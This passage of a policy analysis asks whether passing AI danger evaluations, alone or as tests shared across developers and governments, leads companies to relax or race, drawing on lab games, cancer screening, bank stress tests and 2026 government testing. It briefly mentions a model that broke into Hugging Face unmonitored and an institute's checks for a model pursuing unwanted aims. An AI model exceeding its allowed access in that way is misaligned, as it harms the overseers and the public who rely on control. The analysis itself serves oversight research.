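| Test that misses 40% of dangerous models | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Test that misses 5% of dangerous models | 1.5% | 1.5% |

A more accurate test reduces the danger in both races. If it misses only 5% of dangerous models, a version that passes has a risk of about 1.2%, lower than the cautious version's 2%. Both companies still switch after a pass, but the switch now makes a disaster less likely.

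These figures depend on invented payoffs and assume that companies respond to small differences between them. In the first race, a company gains only 1.3 points, or less than 2%, by switching first to a bold version with an 8% risk. Real managers might not notice this advantage, or might think it too small to justify the risk. Experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examine how people choose in simplified races.

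## Evidence on how people behave after reassurance

People may not respond to good news about danger the way players in a formal model do. The closest evidence comes from games played for small sums of money, cancer screening and bank supervision. Researchers have usually found that reassurance has a small effect, but nobody has measured it among competing AI developers.

### A race in which everyone knew the odds

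In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies, and 340 people completed the race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, worth 1 step, and an unsafe move, worth 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each time, so nobody knew when it would end. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

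Unsafe moves also earned more points in each round, but they raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. That chance was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of the player's moves that were unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, and players knew which applied to them. With a maximum of 60%, someone who played unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

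The first three rows of the table give the average earnings from simple strategies in a race of nine rounds, the expected length. The last row shows what people actually did from the second round on.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points each if both always play safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Points each if both always play unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
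| Points for always playing safe against a rival who never does | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Share of moves that were unsafe | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. People's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their play either.

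This counts against a simple version of risk compensation, under which the 60% group should have played unsafe more often than the 90% group.

The 10% group fits the theory better, because its share of unsafe moves was about 8 percentage points higher. But the researchers added this group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in unsafe moves was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and risk preferences.

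Even taken at face value, the difference cancelled only about 3% of the reduction in risk. If the 10% group had played like the 60% group, a typical winner's risk of a setback would have been about 5.6%. With the extra unsafe moves it was about 6.4%, compared with 33% in the 60% group.

Players' choices followed their rivals' behaviour more closely than the level of risk. The odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the rival's previous move was unsafe as if it was safe. The payoffs help explain this, because even with a maximum risk of 90%, a player whose rival always plays unsafe earns 6.8 points by doing the same and only 5.4 by staying safe. Players also have a strong incentive to play unsafe first, because one unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe. At the 90% maximum, doing so earns about 99 points on average instead of 59.

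The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just moved safely, those further behind were more likely to move unsafely, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full regressions. After making an unsafe move themselves, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to make another. All these findings about rivals and position are exploratory, and they are associations rather than causal effects because each move depends on the whole history of the race.

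The experiment did not test how people respond to a clean evaluation, because players knew the true maximum risk from the start and learned nothing new about it during the race. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a dangerous AI model could also harm rivals and the public. The players were strangers competing for a bonus of at most £5, and they could not consult a safety team or a board.

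The copying could still matter for AI developers. If one company speeds up after a reassuring result, its rivals may speed up too, even if they haven't seen the result or don't believe it. An experiment could test this by leaving both players unsure whether the maximum risk is 10% or 90%, then showing one of them a test result halfway through.

### When groups know where a shared danger begins

A test can also show rivals where a danger begins, which may make them more careful. Climate negotiation researchers have studied this in the laboratory. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) divided 500 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy 20 chips for a common pool, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip in the pool paid each member €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, everyone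 in the group lost €15.

Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only a range, and the computer drew the threshold at random from that range after everyone had contributed.

The width of the range determines whether a selfish player should do their share. Suppose the group is one chip short of the top of the range. The last chip costs €1 and pays back €0.05, for a net cost of €0.95. It lowers the chance of disaster by 1 divided by the width of the range, and avoiding disaster is worth €15 to the player. The chip is worth buying if the range is no wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Its protection is worth €1.50 if the range is 145 to 155 but only €0.75 if it is 140 to 160, so in the second case the player does better by keeping the money.

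| What the group knew about the threshold | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The theory predicted the drop between the second and third rows. The six groups in the second row that were not certain to avoid disaster still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it, while groups in the third row had no chance. Each condition had only ten groups, and each group played the real game once.

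In practice, people learn about a danger as they approach it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, simulated this in a ten-round game with 240 people at an Australian university, who played in groups of six. Of the groups that knew from the start that the threshold was $120, 90% paid in enough, compared with 30% of those that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240.

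Other groups started with the same wide range and received a surprise warning halfway through. Narrowing the range to between $84 and $156 made little difference, and 40% of those groups reached $120. When the warning narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, 70% of groups reached $120. The narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the second half, but with ten groups per condition, the higher success rate could be due to chance.

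The same researchers then tested the effect of worse news. In Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, 750 people played in groups of five. Halfway through, some groups learned that they would probably need about 150 tokens to avoid disaster instead of about 100. These groups raised their contributions sharply, but only 28% to 36% of them reached 150, depending on how precise the warning was. Of the groups that faced an uncertain threshold of around 150 from the start, 28% reached it.

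Certainty also helped less when the threshold was higher. All the groups that knew the threshold was 100 reached it, but only 64% of those that knew it was 150 did. Unlike in earlier experiments, uncertainty did not reduce contributions when the expected threshold was 100, perhaps because the range of possible thresholds was narrower.

These results suggest that AI developers would find it easier to cooperate on restraint if they knew fairly precisely where severe danger begins. Agreeing on a written threshold would not give them that knowledge. Rival companies can agree to stop at 12 solved programs out of 20, but the danger may begin at 9 or at 18. In the experiments, players lost money for missing the real threshold, and they knew how likely each possible value was. Nobody knows those odds for AI. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that cooperation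 suffered most when players did not know the odds.

Groups that knew the threshold was 150 also treated it as a target, contributing close to 150 on average and leaving almost no margin. That was sensible in a game where the threshold was certain, but it would not be for a developer whose tests may understate its model's ability.

The games also differ from AI development in other ways that weaken the comparison. The players could not change the threshold, and in the repeated games they saw everyone's contributions after each round. Contributions added up, so a generous player could make up for a stingy one, whereas a careful AI company cannot undo a rival's dangerous release. The games had no prize for getting ahead, which removes the main reason to race. The warnings were always true, but Barrett and Dannenberg point out that real warning signals can miss a threshold or raise false alarms.

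### After a clear cancer test

Cancer screening allows a more direct test of reassurance, because researchers can randomly decide whom to invite and then follow everyone for years. An all-clear result might make people feel they can neglect their health. Cooper, Harvie and French (2017) call this possibility the "certificate of health effect" in *Do negative screening test results cause false reassurance?*

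In Norway, researchers randomly assigned 13,961 people aged 50 to 55 to a one-time bowel examination or no screening. About 7,100 of them answered questions about smoking, exercise, weight and diet at the start and three years later. According to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest, both groups had improved most of their habits, but the unscreened group had generally improved more.

A longer follow-up covered 5,862 of the participants over 11 years. Each person's score, from 0 to 4, was the number of healthy-living recommendations they followed. The average rose from 1.43 to 1.58 among people invited to screening and from 1.49 to 1.67 among the others. After adjustment, the invited group improved by 0.05 less, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.09. That is equivalent to one person in 20 following one fewer recommendation. In an interview, *Bowel Cancer Screening May Have Small Unwanted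 Lifestyle Effect*, the study's first author, Paula Berstad, called the effect "modest and without clinical importance" but thought it might affect health across a whole population.

The all-clear may not have caused even this small difference. Within the screened group, people with a clear result improved their habits 0.16 points more than people whose examination had found something, which is the opposite of what we would expect from false reassurance. But the researchers did not assign the results at random, and people with a worrying result may have differed in other ways, such as finding it harder to give up smoking.

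About nine in ten people who attend bowel cancer screening get a clear result, according to *Differences in health behavior at 1-year follow-up* (Knudsen, Hjartåker and colleagues, 2016), so a strong effect of reassurance on behavior should have shown up. But the invited group included people who never attended, which would have diluted any effect. People also reported their own habits, and some may have described themselves as healthier than they were.

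Finding the difference required an unscreened group. Without one, the Norwegian participants would have looked as encouraging as those in a British screening trial, who exercised more, ate more fruit and vegetables and smoked less after taking part. Similarly, a company that adds safeguards after a clean evaluation could still be adding fewer than it would have without that evaluation.

Some patients may not feel reassured by a normal test result. Petrie and Sherriff (2013), in *Normal diagnostic test results do not reassure patients*, comment on a meta-analysis of people who had tests although they were unlikely to have a serious disease. Doctors often order such tests hoping to relieve worry. If a normal result doesn't change how worried people are, there is little reason to expect it to make them careless.

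An all-clear may do more harm by making people less alert to later signs of trouble. Cancer Research UK's *A cancer false alarm could discourage people from checking out future symptoms* (2015) describes a systematic review of people whose suspected cancer was ruled out. The reviewers warned that a false alarm could discourage people from seeking help with later symptoms, and linked this to too much reassurance and too little support. Doctors find most cancers after patients report symptoms, so a delayed visit could matter more than a slightly worse diet.

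### Banks that passed before they failed

Banks resemble AI companies more than patients do, because they compete with each other and can prepare for their tests. In a stress test, supervisors estimate how much of a bank's capital, its cushion against losses, would remain after a severe recession.

In July 2010, European supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks, and only seven failed. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. That November, Ireland agreed to an international rescue package of €85 billion, largely because of losses at its banks. In July 2011, eight of 90 banks fell below the new pass mark, a core capital ratio of 5%. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed easily, with a ratio of about 10% in the simulated recession. Three months later it ran short of funding, and governments had to break it up and guarantee its borrowing.

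Dexia's pass shows how a test can accurately measure the wrong thing. The pass mark was based on capital, but the bank relied heavily on short-term borrowing. A bank can have enough capital on paper and still collapse if lenders stop renewing its loans.

These failures are poor evidence that passing a test makes banks reckless, because Dexia and the Irish banks had made most of their bad loans and investments years before the tests. A pass could have weakened the pressure on them to raise more capital, but the dates don't show whether it did.

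Later studies compared banks that went through stress tests with banks that did not. *Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests* (Acharya, Berger and Roman, 2018) found that tested banks reduced their lending, particularly to riskier borrowers. The researchers had considered that tested banks might take more risk, but the evidence went against this.

Kok, Müller, Ongena and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test*. Banks in the 2016 European test later reduced their credit risk relative to banks outside it, and the reduction was larger for banks that supervisors had examined more intensively. Neither higher capital charges nor the publicity around the test had a similar effect.

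Neither study isolates the effect of a pass. Both compared tested banks with untested ones, which tend to be smaller, and the 2016 European test had no pass mark. American supervisors could stop a bank from paying its shareholders after a poor result, so even a bank that had passed had reason to be careful before the next test.

### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

The screening trial gives the strongest evidence that reassurance by itself has little effect on behaviour. The effect would often have to be large to cancel the benefit of a test. In the earlier invented example, a pass lowered the chance that a model was dangerous from 30% to 16%. For the pass to make matters worse overall, the developer would have to respond so carelessly that a dangerous model became nearly twice as harmful. The Norwegian participants changed their behaviour far less than that.

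An AI company can gain market share by moving faster, whereas a patient gains no such advantage by eating badly after a cancer test. A clean result may therefore remove the only thing holding the company back. The race experiment included this competition but no test result, while the screening trial gave test results to people who were not competing. The combination that matters most for AI is still untested, and a small effect in patients does not show that the effect in companies would be small.

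The bank studies come closest to combining the two, and they point towards more caution by banks. However, that caution may have come from supervisors who could examine a bank's books, demand changes and return for another test. The findings would therefore apply better to an AI industry with such supervisors than to one in which developers mostly judge their own results. The warning from Dexia already applies, because it depends only on a test leaving out an important danger.

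The research on cancer scares suggests examining what developers stop monitoring after a reassuring result, as well as when they release a model. A company that monitors less after such a result is also less likely to discover that the result was wrong. OpenAI's failure to monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face is closer to a patient ignoring a symptom than to a company rushing out a product, although it followed an informal underestimate rather than a passed test.

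## Tests recognised by several developers or states

Rivals may copy a company that speeds up after a test finds no danger, and they might do so more readily if they trusted the test too. But so far, developers and governments have tested models together much more often than they have accepted each other's results.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects government bodies that test AI. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

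By July 2025 its members had carried out three joint tests. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes one, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, that checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third tested AI agents. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran its cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). AISI says the exercises were meant to refine best practice in testing. They did not determine whether any developer could release a model.

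The members completed their first guidance for evaluators in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers choosing benchmarks, keeping settings and scoring comparable, drawing out a model's ability and keeping proper logs. Such details can change a verdict. For example, AISI's estimates of cyber ability depended heavily on its token cap, so two institutes with different caps could in good faith put the same model on opposite sides of a threshold.

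Common methods make it easier for one country to accept another's result, but national interests hinder this. Thurnherr (2025), of King's College London, argues that the American and British institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and judge the rest case by case. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), wrote that its testing centre would keep advocating for American interests in the network.

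### Government tests before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models that developers have not yet released. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) reports a total of more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give CAISI a version with few or no safeguards, so refusals are less likely to hide what the model can do.

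CAISI is therefore the nearest thing the leading American companies have to a shared tester. But NIST describes the agreements as a way to share information and encourage voluntary improvements. They do not commit any company to accept a finding about another's model, or to stop if a rival's model proves dangerous.

The British and American institutes also both tested GPT-5's cyber, biological and chemical abilities and its safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic gave AISI an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025, a week before the launch, and AISI looked for signs that the model might pursue unwanted aims. In both cases the developer decided what to do with the findings.

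The American arrangements became more formal on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise any compulsory licence or preclearance.

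Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called this "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". The administration lifted the controls around the end of June, after weeks of negotiations.

The White House then asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved partners, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI opened a limited preview on June 26. CAISI did more testing while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI then set the public launch for July 9.

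In Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a source said that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

Unusually, the original launch date is public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on the day of the preview that the company had been planning an open launch (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). The government's involvement therefore delayed the public launch by 13 days, even if the tests persuaded officials to drop their objection.

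The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Trump administration's framework for AI models is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The administration finished the framework in August but kept it private. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. Other governments would find it hard to recognise the result of a classified test under unpublished rules.

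### When one assessment stands in for another

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their findings that August. The models, which included o3 and Claude Opus 4, were already public, so the findings could not have affected their release. The tests also mainly covered behaviour, such as cooperating with misuse or inventing facts, so a developer could not have used them to show that a model was below a danger threshold.

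The EU's code of practice comes closer to recognition. Its signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a developer may skip this evaluation if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts, or if the model is as safe as one already shown to be safe.

The code allows this comparison only if the reference model has been through the code's full risk assessment or was on the market before the code came out. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards, and the new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick tests of the risk in question. A company usually knows most about its own models, so it will mostly rely on its own earlier assessments, but it could rely on a rival's if it had enough information about the rival's model.

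This saves developers from repeating expensive work on models that add no danger. But if the first assessment was wrong, the exception removes an outside check that might have revealed the mistake. OpenAI's case for gpt-oss had a similar weakness, because it depended partly on the company's earlier rating of o3.

### Washington and Beijing

At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Both governments described the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither government mentioned testing in its description, and the two did not announce that they would recognise any evaluation.

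There are some signs of agreement at a lower level. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled Anthropic's. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), which reported this, wants the two governments to start by discussing how to test for such risks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has called for both sides to exchange evaluation methods, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

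China also has official testers. The developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had worked with an academy under China's industry ministry on "general safety issues".

The American framework gives Chinese companies little reason to take part. It covers closed models that companies submit voluntarily. A source quoted in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the framework relies on companies wanting the US government's favour, and that China doesn't care about that.

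| Arrangement | Who accepts whose result | Effect on release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International network | Members compare methods, with no announced duty to accept each other's verdicts | None known |
| CAISI and AISI tests | The developer receives findings about its own model | The developer decides, at least formally |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Each published its findings about the other's models | None, because the models were already public |
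| US framework, 2026 | The government relies on its own classified tests | Formally none, but the government's requests delayed GPT-5.6 |
| EU code of practice | A developer may rely on the assessment of a comparable model | Can remove the need for an outside evaluation |
| US–China dialogue | No recognition announced in September 2026 | None |

### How a shared pass could add to haste

If several companies rely on the same test, a gap in that test affects all of them. Suppose CAISI's cyber tests leave out one kind of attack. All five of its American partners could release models that are good at that attack, each with an apparently clean result. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass, but it also keeps outside researchers from noticing what is missing. *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations* lists the limited diversity of evaluators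 among the field's problems.

Institutes that run their own tests can still make the same mistake if they follow common guidance. If the guidance recommends elicitation that is too weak, they will all understate the models' abilities.

An official pass also makes it harder for a company's safety team to argue for delaying a launch. The team may persuade its managers that the company's own test was inadequate, but it will find that harder if government scientists have tested the model and raised no objection. After an accident, executives could cite the government's test in court or before a parliament, and officials who had let the release go ahead would have reasons to defend it. Even if a government denies that it gives approvals, as the White House did, others can still treat its lack of objection as approval.

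Demand for such passes will probably grow. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, predicts that many governments will want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its use. An evaluation that several countries accepted would save developers a lot of duplicated work, but any mistake in it would affect all of those countries at once.

People may also keep relying on a pass after the facts behind it have changed. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that changes to a model, its software or its users' behaviour can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they change. Such limits are more important for a widely recognised pass, because more people will go on relying on it once it is out of date.

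When one company passes a shared test, its rivals may feel pressure to release sooner. Suppose company A plans to spend four more weeks on safeguards, then learns that company B has passed the test both need to pass and could launch within days. A now knows that it may lose customers with each extra week of work. An official result is harder for A's managers to dismiss than a guess that B was nearly ready. A race model by Emery-Xu and colleagues makes the related prediction that rivals cut back on safety when they learn they are almost level.

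### What shared tests can prevent

Without a shared test, each company may suspect that its rivals test less strictly than it does. A company that believes this has a reason to relax its own tests, because being more cautious than its rivals would put it at a disadvantage. A single tester with access to every company's models can reduce this suspicion.

A fixed tester also prevents companies from shopping for a lenient one. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contract terms for the same purpose. Suppose three testers each have an independent 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. A company that can try all three and publish only the best result has a 49% chance of getting a clean report for a dangerous model.

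Shared thresholds are also harder to change. Anthropic could revise its own threshold for automated research alone, but it would have to persuade its rivals to change a shared one. They might refuse, especially if the change suited Anthropic's next model. But a bad threshold would also be harder to correct. The American framework doesn't give outsiders this protection, because officials can change an unpublished threshold without the public finding out.

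### Two dangerous models and a 20% miss rate

To illustrate the arithmetic of shared tests, suppose two developers have equally dangerous models. Every test has a 20% chance of missing the danger, and a model goes on sale if its test misses it.

If each developer runs its own test and the errors are independent, both tests catch the danger 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). At least one dangerous model gets through in the other 36% of cases, and both get through in 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

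If both models take the same test and are so alike that it catches either both or neither, both get through in 20% of cases and neither does in the other 80%.

The developers could also keep separate tests and agree to hold back both models if either test finds a danger. A dangerous model is then released only if both tests miss the danger, which happens 4% of the time.

| | Two separate tests | One shared test | Separate tests, one alarm stops both |
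| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one model gets through | 36% | 20% | 4% |
| Both models get through | 4% | 20% | 4% |
| Disaster, if each released model has an independent 50% chance of causing one | 19% | 15% | 3% |

If a single release is enough for disaster, the shared test is safer than separate ones, with a 20% risk rather than 36%. If disaster requires both releases, the shared test is five times as dangerous, with a 20% risk rather than 4%.

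One release is often enough for misuse, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that provides it, and can choose the one from whichever company's tests missed the danger. Disaster might require both releases if competition itself caused the danger, for instance if two companies with similar models each felt forced to hand AI research over to those models before anyone could supervise them properly.

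Most cases probably fall between these extremes. Let d1 be the chance of disaster after one release, d2 the chance after two, and m the miss rate. The overall risk is 2m(1 − m)d1 + m²d2 with separate tests and m × d2 with a shared one. The shared test is more dangerous exactly when d2 is more than twice d1, whatever the miss rate. Both arrangements let through the same number of dangerous models on average, but a shared test makes the misses happen together.

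If the models cause disasters independently, two releases are slightly less than twice as risky as one, so the shared test is slightly safer. For example, if each release has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the overall risk is 3.8% with a shared test and just under 4% with separate tests.

Suppose recognition makes the companies less careful, so that when both pass the shared test, each rushes and the chance that its model causes a disaster rises from 10% to 15%. The overall risk with a shared test is then 5.6%. In this example, even a little extra haste makes the shared test the more dangerous option, because the threshold is a chance of about 10.5% per model.

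A modest improvement in the test can reverse that result again. Developers who combine their money and expertise should be able to build a better test than either could alone. If the shared test missed 14% of dangers instead of 20%, the overall risk would fall to 3.9% even with the rushing. Anyone arguing against shared tests therefore has to show that the added haste raises risk more than the better accuracy lowers it.

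Separate tests may also be less independent than they seem, because companies often use the same published benchmarks and similar methods. If the errors were halfway between independent and identical, at least one dangerous model would get through in 28% of cases, and both would in 12%. Stopping both models after one alarm would then leave a 12% risk of wrongly clearing both, three times the risk with independent errors.

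If one alarm stops everyone, developers with safe models will sometimes stop unnecessarily. If each test raises a false alarm on 10% of safe models, two developers with safe models would have to stop 19% of the time, and five would have to stop 41% of the time.

The rule also assumes that the two models resemble each other. If only one is dangerous, a correct test of the other will not reveal the danger. It would be better for each company to test both models before release. An exchange like the one between OpenAI and Anthropic could do this if it happened earlier and covered dangerous abilities.

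### A shared signal to stop

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed using evaluations to trigger a pause by several developers at once. In their scheme, a model "fails" if testers find a sufficiently dangerous ability. Its developer then stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, and other developers pause work on similar models when they learn of the result. The developer studies the ability and adds protections, with help from outside experts where useful. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold.

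The threshold for a developer to resume work on a model might need to be stricter than the one that caused the pause. The model could have to pass a harder and more varied set of tests first.

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ in how firmly they bind the developers. They also carry different risks under American competition law, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

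| Version | Who makes developers pause | Risk under competition law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides, under public pressure | Little |
| Pausing agreement | The developers bind each other by contract | High, because a court could treat it as an agreement to limit output |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor tests all the developers' models and triggers the pause | Lower, though one company's failure still restricts another's output |
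| Legal requirement | A regulator enforces the pause | Largely removed |

Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor particularly promising as a compromise between what would be good for society and what might actually happen. In the long run, they want the law to require evaluations and pauses.

With a single auditor, shared blind spots are a problem again. Alaga and Schuett also describe a variation with several auditors, in which failing any one auditor's tests pauses every developer. This resembles the arrangement in the table with a 4% risk, and they note that different auditors can find different problems. But it is hard to agree on a common danger level for tests that measure different things.

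They dismissed as overblown the objection that the scheme might create a false sense of security, because they expected people to treat it as one measure among many. That was a reasonable expectation in 2023, but Google DeepMind's current framework contains a clearance clause. A shared test could encourage other developers to adopt similar wording.

Developers could also abuse the pause. A company that is ahead might trigger one dishonestly to hold back its competitors, and a company that is behind might want one to catch up. If companies kept improving their methods during the pause, they might make a sudden leap in ability when it ended. Auditors would also need to confirm that the model a company releases is the one they tested. Alaga and Schuett note that the version of GPT-4 that outside evaluators examined was not the version OpenAI deployed.

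Competition law creates a further imbalance. Under the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, courts ordinarily treat agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering their justification. Even a court that did consider it might reject safety as a defence. Felstead cites a case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding endangered the public.

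Companies could find it legally easier to recognise each other's passes than to stop together after a failure, because a common test that leaves each company free to release is much less likely to look like a limit on output. Recognising passes without agreeing to stop might speed up a race, and the shared test would lack the part most likely to slow it down.

In an essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but it did not promise to pause alone. An agreed test could settle when such a pause should begin, although it could not show where the danger actually starts.

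### Whether recognition has sped anyone up

No observed case shows that rivals hurry more when several of them recognise the same test. Rivals have hardly ever recognised the same test, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that the effect would be small.

GPT-5.6 comes closest, because a government body, CAISI, tested the model before its public launch. But there is no public record of a competitor changing its plans because of the result. On July 17, eight days after the launch, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which performed about as well as the leading American models. Moonshot could not have trained Kimi K3 in eight days, and although it could have moved the model's launch date, nothing indicates that it did so because of CAISI's test.

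The reaction in the United States points to a different source of pressure, a rival outside the American testing system. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called Kimi K3 "concerning" and warned that America could lose the race if it restricted itself with rules, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. A competitor can evidently create urgency without passing any test that others recognise.

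To detect amplification, researchers would need to know when rivals learned that a model had passed a recognised test, and how they then changed their planned launch dates and safeguards. They could compare these changes with what rivals did when they had not heard that a model had passed. CAISI tests models from several competitors, so it might be able to supply some of the dates.

Even with those records, a coincidence could look like a response. Two companies might both bring their launches forward because of the same trade fair or a new supply of chips. To address this, a testing body could choose at random when it tells each rival about a pass. If rivals that heard early moved their launches forward by more than those that heard late, the news would be the likely cause.

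The number of models would limit what such a study could detect. CAISI had tested about 40 models by May 2026. If shifts in planned launch dates normally have a standard deviation of 20 days, a study with that many models, split into two groups of 20, would have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of about 18 days. Detecting a five-day shift with the same reliability would require about 250 models in each group.
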